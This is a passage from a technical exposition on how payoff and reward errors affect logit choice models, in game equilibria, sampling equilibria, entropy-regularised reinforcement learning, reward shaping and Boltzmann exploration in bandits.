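The feedback works in the opposite direction in matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If the second player shows heads with probability y, heads is worth 2(2y − 1) more than tails to the first player. If the first player shows heads with probability x, heads is worth 2(2x − 1) less than tails to the second. In equilibrium, both probabilities are one half.

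Now let λ = 3, and suppose the analyst overestimates the first player's payoff from heads by 0.1. The direct effect is to raise that player's predicted probability of heads by 3 × 0.1/4, or 7.5 percentage points. But each one-point increase in this probability lowers the second player's probability of heads by three points, which in turn lowers the first player's by nine points. This feedback of −9 reduces the total effect to a tenth of the direct effect, or 0.75 points. The second player's probability of heads falls by three times that, or 2.25 points.

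An analyst who is wrong only about the first player's payoffs thus makes a larger error in predicting the second player's choices than the first's. As λ grows without limit, the change in the first player's choices shrinks to zero and the change in the second player's approaches 2.5 points. These limits match the Nash equilibrium, in which each player gives a best reply to the other. When both players randomise in that equilibrium, each one's probabilities must make the *other* player indifferent between heads and tails, so they depend only on the other player's payoffs.

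### Conditions for a unique and stable equilibrium

Adding up rounds of responses worked for the commuters because each round was smaller than the last. In matching pennies, the effects on the first player start with the direct effect, and each one after that is −9 times the one before. If both players fully revised their probabilities in every round, they would move away from the equilibrium. The equilibrium is still unique, and players who adjust gradually reach it.

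Wang's May 2026 preprint, *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points*, gives a general condition that rules out these problems. Suppose payoffs are a matrix W times the choice probabilities, plus constants. Let w be the largest possible ratio of a payoff change to the probability change that causes it, measuring both by Euclidean length and ignoring any part of the payoff change common to all options. Because the logit rule's Lipschitz constant is λ/2, one round of responses multiplies any difference in probabilities by at most q = λw/2. If λw is below 2, differences shrink in every round, so there is exactly one equilibrium, and both repeated revision and gradual adjustment lead to it from any starting point.

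Researchers had usually relied on the condition λw < 1, which comes from taking the rule's sensitivity to be λ instead of λ/2. Wang's constant of 2 cannot be improved in general, because in the commuter example w equals a and the equilibrium stops being unique exactly when λa passes 2. Wang's condition also extends, with the same constant, to any number of players with different precisions.

A bound on the effect of payoff errors follows from the same argument. If we start from the old equilibrium and apply the rule with the new payoffs once, the probabilities move by the direct effect. Each later round moves them by at most q times the previous round, so the new equilibrium lies within

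direct effect / (1 − q)

of the old one. For the commuters this was the approximate size of the change. Here it is an upper limit, valid for any number of options and for errors of any size.

A game that fails the condition can still have a single equilibrium. For example, q is 3 in matching pennies with λ = 3, but the feedback reduces errors. Wang also proves a less demanding condition for games in which W is symmetric, which replaces w with the largest eigenvalue of W (after the same adjustment for common changes). If commuters dislike crowds, this eigenvalue is negative, and the equilibrium is unique at every λ.

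### Judging payoffs from a few other people

The logit equilibrium assumes that players know how often the others choose each option. Osawa replaces this knowledge with a sample. Each member of a large population observes k randomly chosen others, treats their choices as representative, calculates the payoffs, and applies the logit rule. In a sampling logit equilibrium, the resulting choice frequencies equal those in the population being sampled.

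In a game, the payoff errors depend on how people behave. They are zero when everybody does the same thing, because every sample is then correct, and largest when the population is evenly divided. Suppose two people each gain 2 if they both use messaging app A, 1 if they both use app B, and nothing if their apps differ. If a share x of the population uses A, A is worth 3x − 1 more than B on average, and an estimate of this difference from a sample of k people has variance 9x(1 − x)/k.

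Such errors make people choose the worse option more often, because of the variance premium described earlier. Suppose 20% of people use A and λ is 4. If everyone knew this share, 16.8% would choose A. The figure rises to 21.1% if each person estimates the share by observing 20 others, and the second-order formula approximates it as 22.1%.

With full information, fewer people choose A than already use it, so A declines. Samples of 20 raise the number who choose A above the number who already use it, so A spreads instead. Sampling lowers the share A needs to spread from 23.5% to about 18.5%.

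A second distortion, the curvature premium, appears when payoffs are not linear in the shares. In one of Osawa's examples, the cost of a congested option is twice the square of the share of people using it. If half the population uses it, the true cost is 0.5. Estimates from samples of ten people average 0.55, because overstating the share raises the estimated cost more than understating it by the same amount lowers it. A different method of estimating payoffs could change or remove this premium. When λ is high, it is usually much smaller than the variance premium.

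For large samples, a sampling logit equilibrium is close to an ordinary logit equilibrium of a game whose payoffs include both premiums. The sample has to be large relative to λ², which means hundreds of observations when λ is 10. Osawa also shows that if the error in the choice probabilities is small enough, the distance between the approximate and correct equilibria is at most 2/γ times that error, where γ measures how far the game is from a point at which equilibria appear or disappear. In a game with two options, γ is the difference between 1 and the feedback, so the bound is twice the value given by the commuters' formula.

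Sampling also weakens the feedback, because people with imprecise estimates of others' behavior respond less when that behavior changes. If the commuters with a = 1.8 each observe only ten others, the feedback falls from 0.90 to 0.84, and the effect of overrating the train by 0.02 falls from 4.8 percentage points to 2.9.

### When sampling error and choice noise are of similar size

The approximation fails if people's choices become more precise as fast as their information improves. Sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, and the randomness in choice shrinks in proportion to 1/λ. If λ grows in proportion to √k, both approach zero, but neither becomes negligible compared with the other.

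Osawa solves this case for games with linear payoffs, near a Nash equilibrium in which people use every option. The sampling logit equilibrium approaches the Nash equilibrium at the rate 1/√k. The remaining gap is the same as if each person added two random terms to the payoffs, a normal error from sampling and a Gumbel shock from the logit rule. The model becomes a probit model when sampling error dominates, and the logit rule with a variance premium when choice noise dominates.

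For the messaging apps, people are indifferent when one third of the population uses A. With k = 10,000 and λ = 100, choice noise alone puts the tipping point 0.23 percentage points below one third, and sampling error alone puts it 0.20 points below. Together they put it about 0.31 points below, so adding the two separate effects would overstate the total.

### Small samples and the choice between equilibria

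Very small samples can rule out multiple equilibria. Osawa proves that when each person observes one other person, every game has exactly one sampling logit equilibrium, and gradual adjustment leads to it from any starting point. The same is true of every game with two options when each person observes two others.

In a coordination game where matching on A is worth s and matching on B is worth a smaller amount t, the equilibrium is unique at every noise level if and only if s is at least (k − 1)t. As λ grows, this equilibrium approaches the one where everyone chooses A. Game theorists call that outcome risk-dominant, because A is the better choice for someone who thinks the population is evenly split.

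The messaging apps have s = 2 and t = 1, so the condition holds for samples of up to three. A becomes the better choice once a third of the population uses it, and a single user of A in a sample of three or fewer is enough to reach that threshold, so a few early users can make A spread. With four or more observations, B still looks better when only one person in the sample uses A, and both apps can persist if λ is high enough.

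In a three-option game from H. Peyton Young's 1993 work on conventions, more information makes the outcome harder to predict. Fully informed logit players can settle in more than one place, but when each player has two observations and λ is about 3.3, the whole population ends up near one option. Osawa warns against extending the large-sample results to such small samples, and treats λ and the number of observations, k, as given, although people could presumably choose how much to observe.

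### Players who revise one at a time

In many settings, people react to others' current actions rather than to the long-run probabilities of those actions. In logit dynamics, which describe this behavior, one randomly chosen player revises her choice by the logit rule each period while the others keep theirs.

In a potential game, a single function of everyone's choices, called the potential, changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player switches. For two friends choosing between the messaging apps, the potential is their common payoff, which is 2 if both use A, 1 if both use B and 0 otherwise. In the long run, each combination of choices in a potential game occurs with a frequency proportional to exp(λ × potential).

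To see why, take two combinations that differ in one player's choice. This player is equally likely to get a chance to revise in both. The logit probabilities of moving in either direction have the same denominator, so their ratio is exp(λ × change in potential). If the combinations have the frequencies just given, moves from the first to the second are as common as moves back, so the frequencies stay constant. With λ = 1, the friends both use A 61% of the time and both use B 22% of the time. They use different apps 17% of the time, compared with 32% in the logit equilibrium, where neither can react to the other's current choice.

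Here the logit rule applies to whole combinations of choices, with the potential as the payoff. If the game is still a potential game after a payoff error, all the earlier results hold with the error in the potential in place of e. But individual players' errors add up in the potential. If 100 players each overrate A by 0.02, the potential is too high by 2 when they all choose A and correct when none do, so the error spread is 2. With λ = 1, the probability of some events could then change by up to 46 percentage points.

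An error can also produce a game that has no potential. Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2013), in *Dynamics in near-potential games*, measure how far a game is from a potential game by δ, the largest difference between the two games in what any player gains by switching options. The probability of any single revision then differs between the games by a factor of at most exp(2λδ). They use a theorem that expresses the long-run frequency of each combination as a sum of products of M − 1 revision probabilities, where M is the number of combinations, to show that no long-run frequency can differ between the two games by more than tanh(λδ(M − 1)).

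For the two friends, M is 4, and with λ = 1 and δ = 0.02 the limit is six percentage points. Because δ is the error spread of each player's payoffs, we can use the earlier bound exp(λΔ) on probability ratios to halve the exponent, which lowers the limit to three percentage points. Ten friends have 1,024 combinations, so the limit is practically 100 points even with the smaller exponent. The limit assumes the worst possible arrangement of errors, and real errors may have much less effect, but it guarantees nothing for large groups.

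The limit also becomes uninformative as λ grows. *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* shows that a weaker guarantee still holds. As precision becomes perfect, only combinations whose potential is within 4δ(M − 1) of the maximum keep a positive frequency. For the two friends this margin is 0.24, so both still end up using A. Lim and Shamma (2013), in *Robustness of stochastic stability in game theoretic learning*, also bound the effect of small errors in a game's parameters on long-run play. They prove that if the game changes slowly enough, play follows the game's most likely outcomes, and they apply the results to mobile robots that spread out to cover an area.

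### Risk attitudes as payoff errors

As the card-matching experiment of Melo and colleagues suggested, treating winnings as the payoff is itself a payoff error if people dislike risk.

Suppose the first player in a version of matching pennies wins 9 if both coins show heads and 1 if both show tails, and the second player wins 1 if they differ. All other payoffs are 0. If the players value an amount of money at its square root, the 9 is worth 3 to the first player and the other payoffs stay the same. With λ = 3, the first player shows heads 64% of the time and the second player 30%. An analyst who knows λ but equates money with payoff will predict 80% and 15%. Both predictions are off by about 15 percentage points, although the analyst misjudged only one of the first player's payoffs and none of the second's.

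Fitting λ does not fix the analyst's model. With money as the payoff, the first player's behaviour implies a λ of 0.29 and the second player's a λ of 3.0. If the analyst assumes that all players have the same precision, no single λ fits both. If he lets precision differ, he may conclude that the first player is careless, when that player values large prizes less than the analyst assumed.

### Comparing models on unseen games

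Wright and Leyton-Brown tested how well the logit equilibrium and competing models predict people's choices in games they are playing for the first time. They combined data from ten studies, covering 142 two-player games and 13,863 choices. They fitted each model to nine tenths of the games, scored it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this over many random divisions. The score is the probability the model assigns to the observed choices, divided by their probability under uniform random choice.

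The rival models assume that people reason only a few steps ahead. In the simplest one, level-0 players choose at random, level-1 players give the best reply to level-0 players, and so on. A variant called Poisson cognitive hierarchy, in which players reply to a mixture of all lower levels, scored about 10^90 on the combined data. The logit equilibrium did worse, although it beat the rival models on five of the individual datasets.

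Quantal level-k, which combines both ideas, scored about 10^109. Its players reason at most two steps and respond to their beliefs by the logit rule. Wright and Leyton-Brown then found a simpler version with two parameters, which combines the logit rule with the cognitive hierarchy and scored about 10^110.

These results support the logit rule as a description of how people respond to payoffs, since adding it improved the step-by-step models by many orders of magnitude. But they count against the assumption that players correctly anticipate each other. Someone with wrong beliefs about her opponents also has wrong estimates of her own payoffs, and the best models include such errors. In quantal level-k, the fitted precision of level-1 players was 0.16 per US cent, but level-2 players acted as if level-1 players had a precision of 0.05. Wright and Leyton-Brown suggest that this low figure may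 partly make up for the model's assumption that level-2 players ignore level-0 players.

The Nash equilibrium did much worse. In 82% of the games, every Nash equilibrium gave zero probability to some choice that people made, so Wright and Leyton-Brown had to add a probability that a player chooses uniformly at random. The fitted probability was well over one half.

All these data come from games that people had not practised, and experience might correct their beliefs about opponents. Osawa cites a 2008 comparison by Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura in which models with sampling often fitted observed play better than quantal response equilibrium did. This suggests errors from limited observation matter too.

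### Why precision may stay limited

McKelvey and Palfrey expected players to estimate payoffs more precisely as they gained experience, which would raise λ and bring play closer to a Nash equilibrium. In *Endogenous Barriers to Learning*, Compte (2025) points out that experience improves these estimates only while the other players' behaviour stays the same. If higher precision makes play unstable, past observations no longer describe current payoffs, and precision stops rising.

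He turns this into a prediction with no free parameter. He starts at λ = 0, where everyone chooses at random, and raises λ in small steps. At each step, all players repeatedly apply the logit rule to each other's latest probabilities, and he stops when play no longer settles down. The last stable λ is the limit precision, and the probabilities at that point are the prediction. In ordinary matching pennies, with wins and losses of 1, the limit is λ = 1. In the commuter game with even a slight advantage for one side, play stays stable however high λ goes, and almost everyone ends up on that side. An error about which side has the advantage therefore still reverses the prediction.

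Compte's method makes the forecast independent of the units of the payoffs, because multiplying all payoffs by ten divides the limit precision by ten. He notes that this agrees with experiments published in 2000 by McKelvey, Palfrey and Roberto Weber, in which changing the scale of all payoffs had little effect, contrary to what a fixed λ would predict. An analyst who gets every payoff wrong by the same factor would therefore make the same forecast as with the correct payoffs.

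Other payoff errors can change the predictions a great deal. One of Compte's examples has four actions. The first three beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and the fourth is the best reply to itself. Let θ be the payoff from playing the first action against the fourth. If θ is 0.49, precision λ rises without limit and everybody plays the fourth action. If θ is 0.50, λ stops rising at 3.02, where play becomes unstable, and only 43% of choices are the fourth action. The unstable range is narrow in this case, since play is stable again once λ exceeds 3.24. If θ is 0.9, the range runs from 2.42 to 29, so players could hardly get past it by chance.

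Compte applies the method to games in which people are known to depart from the Nash equilibrium. In one version of the centipede game, two players each choose a time from 1 to 100 at which to leave, and a pot grows until the first one leaves and takes 70% of it. Each would like to leave just before the other, so very precise players leave almost immediately. But precision stops rising at 0.3, where the most common time is 42. At precisions between 0.31 and 29.9, play cycles. Players undercut each other until the pot is so small that they lose little by waiting, and then choose late times again.

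The spread of choices in two centipede experiments, one with six decision points and one with twelve, was also similar to the forecast. However, people left earlier than it predicts, and earlier than would have earned them the most money against their actual opponents. Compte suggests that they might wait longer with more experience, or that they dislike risk when the stakes are large. If people value an amount of money x at x^c, with c below 1, they play as if the pot grew more slowly, and so leave sooner. The gap between forecast and data may therefore come from the payoffs he assumed.

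He also adds a second source of error, in which players sometimes choose an option next to the one they intended. Moderate errors of this kind make play more stable, so the limit precision rises. In the centipede game, however, the overall distribution of choices barely changes, because the two kinds of noise largely replace each other. In the traveller's dilemma, where the player with the lower claim gets a bonus at the other's expense, the result depends on the size of the bonus. With a bonus of 80, even small errors of this kind remove the barrier, and play reaches the Nash equilibrium.

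The argument depends on how quickly people respond to each other. Compte assumes that all players revise completely in every round, but acknowledges that more gradual adjustment would raise the limit precision and bring the forecast closer to a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies between two large populations with λ = 3, play settles down if fewer than a fifth of each population revise in any round. Slower revision keeps play stable at higher precision, and with continuous adjustment there is no upper limit on that precision.

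## Payoff errors in planning and learning over time

Many choices determine which choices come later. In each state, the chooser takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, where she chooses again. The payoff in the logit rule is then the action's long-run value, which is its immediate reward plus the value of what follows. A mistake about one reward therefore affects the estimated value of every earlier action that can lead to it.

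### Reward errors in long-run values

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of a reward one step ahead relative to the same reward now. A reward two steps ahead has weight γ², and so on. With γ = 0.99, receiving a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1/(1 − γ), or 100.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe two standard ways of combining the logit rule with planning. In one, the chooser values each action as if she would act optimally ever after, and then applies the logit rule. In the other, she allows for the randomness of her later choices and maximises her discounted rewards plus 1/λ times the entropy of each choice. Entropy, −Σ_i p_i log p_i, is highest when all options are equally likely. In this second model, the value Q(s, a) of action a in state s satisfies

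Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)], where V(s) = (1/λ) log Σ_a exp(λQ(s, a)).

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, E is the average over the states the action may lead to, and V(s) is the value of being in state s. She then chooses by the logit rule, with Q as the payoff.

Suppose every estimated reward is within ε of the true one, and let D be the largest resulting error in Q. If no Q is off by more than D, each exponential is off by at most a factor of exp(λD). So is their sum, which means that V is off by at most D. Putting this into the recursion gives D ≤ ε + γD, or

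D ≤ ε/(1 − γ).

The same argument with ε = 0 shows that applying the recursion to two different guesses about the values shrinks the gap between them by a factor of γ, so the recursion has exactly one solution. *A Regularized Approach to Sparse Optimal Policy in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves this contraction for a general family of penalties, and it also holds when the chooser plans to act optimally later. Without discounting, the formula gives no limit.

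With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the values can be off by 1. If one action's value is 1 too high and another's is 1 too low, then with λ = 5 the odds between them are wrong by a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000. For example, suppose the commuter must choose permanently between a home near the station and an equally good one near the bus stop. An analyst who overestimates the payoff of each day's train journey by 0.01 and underestimates that of each day's bus journey by 0.01 will predict that she chooses the home near the station with probability 99.995%, when the correct probability is 50%.

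If she can choose afresh every morning, the same errors barely change the predicted odds. Her choice today doesn't affect tomorrow's situation, so any error in tomorrow's value is the same for both options and cancels. Only today's error spread of 0.02 remains, which puts the odds off by a factor of 1.11. If she buys a ticket that commits her to one option for ten days, the factor is 2.6. Reward errors therefore build up only while the consequences of the two actions differ.

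True differences build up in the same way. If living near the station is better by 0.03 a day, the true gap in value is 3, and an error of 1 in each value cannot reverse the ranking. The analyst can rank the homes wrongly only if the true daily gap is below 0.02, which is also the threshold for a single day.

### Reward errors that cancel

Adding a constant c to every reward in an endless task raises every long-run value by c/(1 − γ), so the logit probabilities stay the same. They change if the agent can end the task, because the agent keeps earning the constant only if it carries on. For example, if c = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, an agent choosing between stopping and carrying on forever overrates carrying on by 1. With λ = 5, this multiplies the odds of carrying on by about 148.

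*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for learning algorithms, includes a pair of tasks that isolate this problem. The agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state that ends the episode. All rewards are +1 in the first task and −1 in the second. The rewards differ only by a constant, but the agent should keep going in the first task and end the episode in the second. An algorithm that wrongly learns negative rewards everywhere will end episodes early, so it appears to succeed in the second task.

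Rewards that developers infer from people's preferences are prone to this error. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) examines the usual model, in which people compare two short segments of behaviour by the logit rule and each segment's payoff is the sum of its rewards. If the segments are equally long, adding a constant to every step's reward changes both sums by the same amount, so the comparisons cannot reveal the constant. Suppose the true reward is −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal. A learned reward of +1 per step fits the comparisons equally well, but an agent that maximises it will avoid the goal.

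*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) suggests treating a finished episode as one that continues forever with a reward of 0. Segments that include these extra steps show how rewards during the task compare with zero, which determines the constant. Another common solution is to give every episode the same length, so the agent cannot gain or lose by stopping.

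Much larger errors can cancel too. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied rewards that designers add to guide a learning agent. They proved that the best behaviour stays the same if the addition for moving from state s to state s′ has the form

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where the potential Φ can be any function of the state. For example, let γ = 0.99, and let the potential be 0 at home and 5 at the station. Going to the station earns an extra 4.95. Going home again earns an extra −5, worth −4.95 after discounting by one step, so the round trip gains nothing.

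Over a longer path, each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so the additions sum to −Φ(s), where s is the starting state, plus a term for the final state that discounting shrinks to zero. This changes the value of every action available in s by the same amount, which leaves the logit choice probabilities unchanged. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, makes this point for any rule that depends only on differences between values, and *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the theory to the entropy-regularised recursion.

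A constant reward error is the special case where Φ is −c/(1 − γ) everywhere. In tasks that end, the error does not cancel, because the potential in the final state is not zero. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains that the term this leaves can change the best behaviour under any potential, since its size depends on where the episode ends. Setting the potential to zero in every final state removes this term.

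Skalse and Abate prove that two sets of rewards lead to the same logit choices exactly when they differ only by potential-based shaping and changes that leave each action's average reward the same. For example, overrating a punctual train and underrating a late one does not affect the choices if the errors average zero. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number preserves the best behaviour but not the logit choices.

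Whether an error cancels also depends on the discount factor and on where each action leads. If an agent uses the shaped rewards from the commuting example with γ = 0.9, only 0.9Φ(s′) − Φ(s) cancels. The remaining 0.09Φ(s′) gives the agent an extra 0.45 every time it arrives at the station. Skalse and Abate conclude that rewards inferred from behaviour are safe to use in the environment where the analyst learned them but may fail in a new one. They also find that even a small mistake about the discount factor can cause very large errors in the inferred rewards.

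### Errors along a path

Now suppose that at every state the errors in the long-run values have a spread of at most Δ, and consider everything that the chooser does over H steps. A path's probability is the product of the probabilities of her choices and of the moves between states that follow them. A forecast with wrong values but correct knowledge of the environment has the same probabilities for the moves. They cancel in the ratio of the path's true probability to its forecast probability, and the logarithm of this ratio is the sum of the log-ratios for the individual choices. Averaging over the true paths gives the chain rule: the KL divergence between the path distributions is the sum, over the steps, of the average divergence at the states she visits. By the earlier limit for one choice, each of these is at most λ²Δ²/8, so

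KL divergence over H steps ≤ Hλ²Δ²/8.

Pinsker's inequality then gives a total variation distance of at most λΔ√H/4. If λΔ = 0.2, the probability of a single choice can change by at most 5 percentage points, and the probability of an event that depends on a whole path of 100 steps can change by at most 50. Adding up 5 points per step would give a limit of 500 points, which is uninformative because a probability can't change by more than 100.

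Errors nearly this large can occur. Suppose the commuter makes 100 separate choices, taking the train with probability 47.5% each time, and an analyst puts that probability at 52.5%. The true probability that she takes the train on more than 50 days is a little over a quarter, but he predicts almost two thirds, an error of 38 points. His forecast for any one day is off by only 5 points, and he predicts an average total of 52.5 train journeys instead of 47.5.

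When actions have lasting effects, forecasting long paths accurately requires very accurate rewards. With λ = 5 and γ = 0.99, a limit on reward errors alone guarantees λΔ ≤ 0.2 only if every reward is within 0.0002 of its true value. If rewards can be off by as much as ε = 0.01, λΔ could be as high as 10, and the limit on the path's forecast error is useless even for a single step.

### Averaging values with logit weights

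The recursion above values a state by the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. It may seem more natural to average the actions' values, weighted by the agent's probability of choosing each one: V(s) = Σ_a p_a Q(s, a). SARSA, a standard learning algorithm, does this implicitly, because it updates its estimates using the action the agent actually takes next.

Raising the best action's value also makes the agent choose it more often, so the average can rise by more than the value did. The derivative of the average with respect to Q(s, a) is p_a(1 + λ(Q(s, a) − V(s))), which can exceed 1. With two actions whose values differ by 2.4/λ, raising the better one by a small amount raises the average by 1.10 times that amount. If the worse one also falls by the same amount, the average rises by 1.20 times that amount. When γ is above 0.83, a round of updating can therefore make an error larger, and the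 argument for a single solution no longer holds.

Suppose an agent can stop and receive 1, or carry on, receive 0.04 and face the same choice again, with γ = 0.98 and λ = 10. Carrying on forever is worth 0.04/0.02, or 2. If the agent believes the state is worth 2.00, it almost always carries on, and the weighted average of the two options' values is again about 2.00. But if it believes the state is worth 1.03, carrying on seems worth only 1.05, so it carries on 63% of the time, and the average is again 1.03. Repeated updating leads to the lower value if the initial guess is below about 1.28, and to the upper value if it is higher.

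A tiny reward error can then have a large effect. When the reward for carrying on is 0.049, the lower solution is 1.08. At 0.050 that solution no longer exists, and an agent that starts from a low guess ends up at 2.50. The formula ε/(1 − γ) would limit the effect of this 0.001 change in reward to 0.05.

Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, give what they believe is the first published example with two distinct solutions, a problem with two states and two actions. With γ = 0.98 and λ = 16.55, SARSA's estimates never settled, because random updates kept pushing them from one solution to the other. They recommend replacing the weighted average with an operator called mellowmax,

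V(s) = (1/λ) log( (1/n) Σ_a exp(λQ(s, a)) ),

where n is the number of actions. This is the value in the entropy-regularised recursion minus log(n)/λ, so it cannot magnify errors, and the limit of ε/(1 − γ) applies again. To choose actions, the agent uses the logit rule with a different precision in each state, set so that the average value of its choices equals the mellowmax value.

Subtracting log(n)/λ also prevents duplicate options from inflating a state's value. In the entropy-regularised recursion, listing a state's only action twice adds log(2)/λ to the state's value at each visit. With λ = 5 and γ = 0.99, an agent that stays there forever overestimates the state's value by 13.9, far more than a reward error of 0.01 would cause. With mellowmax, the duplicate doesn't change the value.

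A single solution can still be a poor one, however. In the stopping problem with a reward of 0.04, mellowmax gives the state a value of 1.02, although continuing forever would earn 2. Mellowmax is the maximum regularised payoff with a uniform reference distribution, so choosing one of two actions almost every time carries a penalty of log(2)/10, or 0.069, per step, which is more than the 0.04 the agent earns.

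Asadi and Littman tested how often the weighted average fails by generating 200 random problems and repeating the updates up to 1,000 times on each. With the weighted average, 8 problems did not finish and 3 had several solutions, while mellowmax had neither failure. In a simulated taxi task, the ordinary logit rule did about as well as their method, so the instability appears to be uncommon. When estimates are noisy, taking the highest estimated value gives a result that is too high on average. *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* (2018) finds that both the weighted average and mellowmax reduce this bias.

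### Learning from one's own choices

An agent that learns from experience creates some of its own payoff errors, because its choices determine what it observes. It tries an overrated option often and discovers the mistake, but it seldom tries an underrated one, so that mistake persists. With λ = 10, an agent that thinks one of two options is worse by 0.5 tries it about once in 150 rounds.

Errors that eventually cancel can still slow learning. Wiewiora proves that adding potential-based rewards has exactly the same effect on a learner's updates as raising its starting estimates by Φ(s). A badly chosen potential is therefore equivalent to badly chosen starting estimates. When the learner has to find a distant goal, starting estimates that are too low can make the search time grow exponentially with the number of states and actions.

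The simplest setting for studying this problem is a multi-armed bandit, where an agent repeatedly chooses among K options with unknown average rewards. Its regret is the expected total reward it loses by not always choosing the best option. *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2017) analyses an agent that applies the logit rule to the average reward it has received from each option so far, with a precision λ_t that changes with the round t.

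They first suppose that the agent has two options and already knows their average rewards, which differ by g. It chooses the worse option with probability about exp(−λ_t g). To keep regret over T rounds to the best possible order, log(T)/g, λ_t has to grow at least about as fast as log(t)/g. For g = 0.1, that is 10 log(t).

But if the agent does not know the averages, such fast growth can make it give up on the better option. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that if λ_t exceeds 2 log(t) from the start, regret grows in proportion to T on some problems. In their example, one option always pays 0.5 and the other pays 1 with a probability slightly above one half and otherwise 0. Suppose that probability is 0.6, so that g = 0.1, and the agent tries each option once and then uses λ_t = 10 log(t). With probability 40%, the better option pays 0 on its first trial. Its estimate is then 0.5 below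 the other's, and the agent chooses it in round t with probability 1/(1 + t⁵), so the chance that the agent ever tries it again is less than 0.6%.

Keeping λ low for long enough before raising it solves this problem, but the agent has to know g and T to choose the right moment. In the schedule that Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues analyse, the initial phase lasts about 120,000 rounds when there are two options, g = 0.1 and T is one million. Regret still grows only with log(T), but in proportion to 1/g² instead of 1/g.

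The main remedy that Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues propose is to change the scale of the Gumbel shocks in McFadden's derivation. The scale is normally 1/λ for every option, but they give option i a scale of C/√N_i, where N_i is the number of times the agent has tried it and C is a constant. The shocks then shrink at the same rate as the typical error in the option's average reward. In the example, setting C = 0.5 gives the option that paid 0 on its only trial a shock scale of 0.5 until the agent tries it again. That scale is as large as the estimated gap, so the agent tries the option again after only a few rounds on average.

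If g is the smallest gap between the best option and any other, the agent's regret is at most of the order of K log²(T)/g, slightly above the best possible. The agent does not need to know g or T. The constant C should match the spread of the rewards. If it is set too low, the guarantee still holds but is exponentially weaker. A further version replaces the average reward with an estimate that limits the influence of extreme observations, and has the same guarantee for heavy-tailed rewards with a finite variance. *Almost Boltzmann Exploration* (2019) offers a simpler solution, alternating the ordinary logit rule with increasingly long phases of purely random choice. The regret is then of the order of K log^(1+α)(T), for any positive α the designer chooses.

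Giving up on a good option matters less when many others are almost as good. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits*, consider m options that each succeed or fail, with unknown success rates drawn at random. They assume that the share of options with a success rate within x of 1 is roughly proportional to x when x is small. The agent tries every option once, then follows the logit rule with a precision that grows in proportion to log(t), where t is the round, and doesn't adjust for uncertainty. Its average regret over T rounds is of order m + T/m, apart from logarithmic factors. The first term is the regret from trying every option once. The second falls as m rises because the agent has more near-perfect options left if it gives up on one. With about √T options, the regret is of order √T, which is close to the best possible in this setting.

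For instance, if the success rates of 100 options are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, about ten are above 90%. An agent that has bad luck with the best option will probably settle on another of the ten. The theorem gives no such guarantee for an agent that has only two options or whose good options are rare.

Overman and Bayati suggest this may help explain why language models can improve through training on automatically checked answers without any special method of exploration. A model that already gives correct answers fairly often resembles an agent with many good options. They present this as an analogy, because their theorem does not cover such training. In their simulations, agents with even noisy prior information about each option did better still when they used it in their estimates and skipped the initial trials. When there were many options, these agents also outperformed standard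 methods that track uncertainty.
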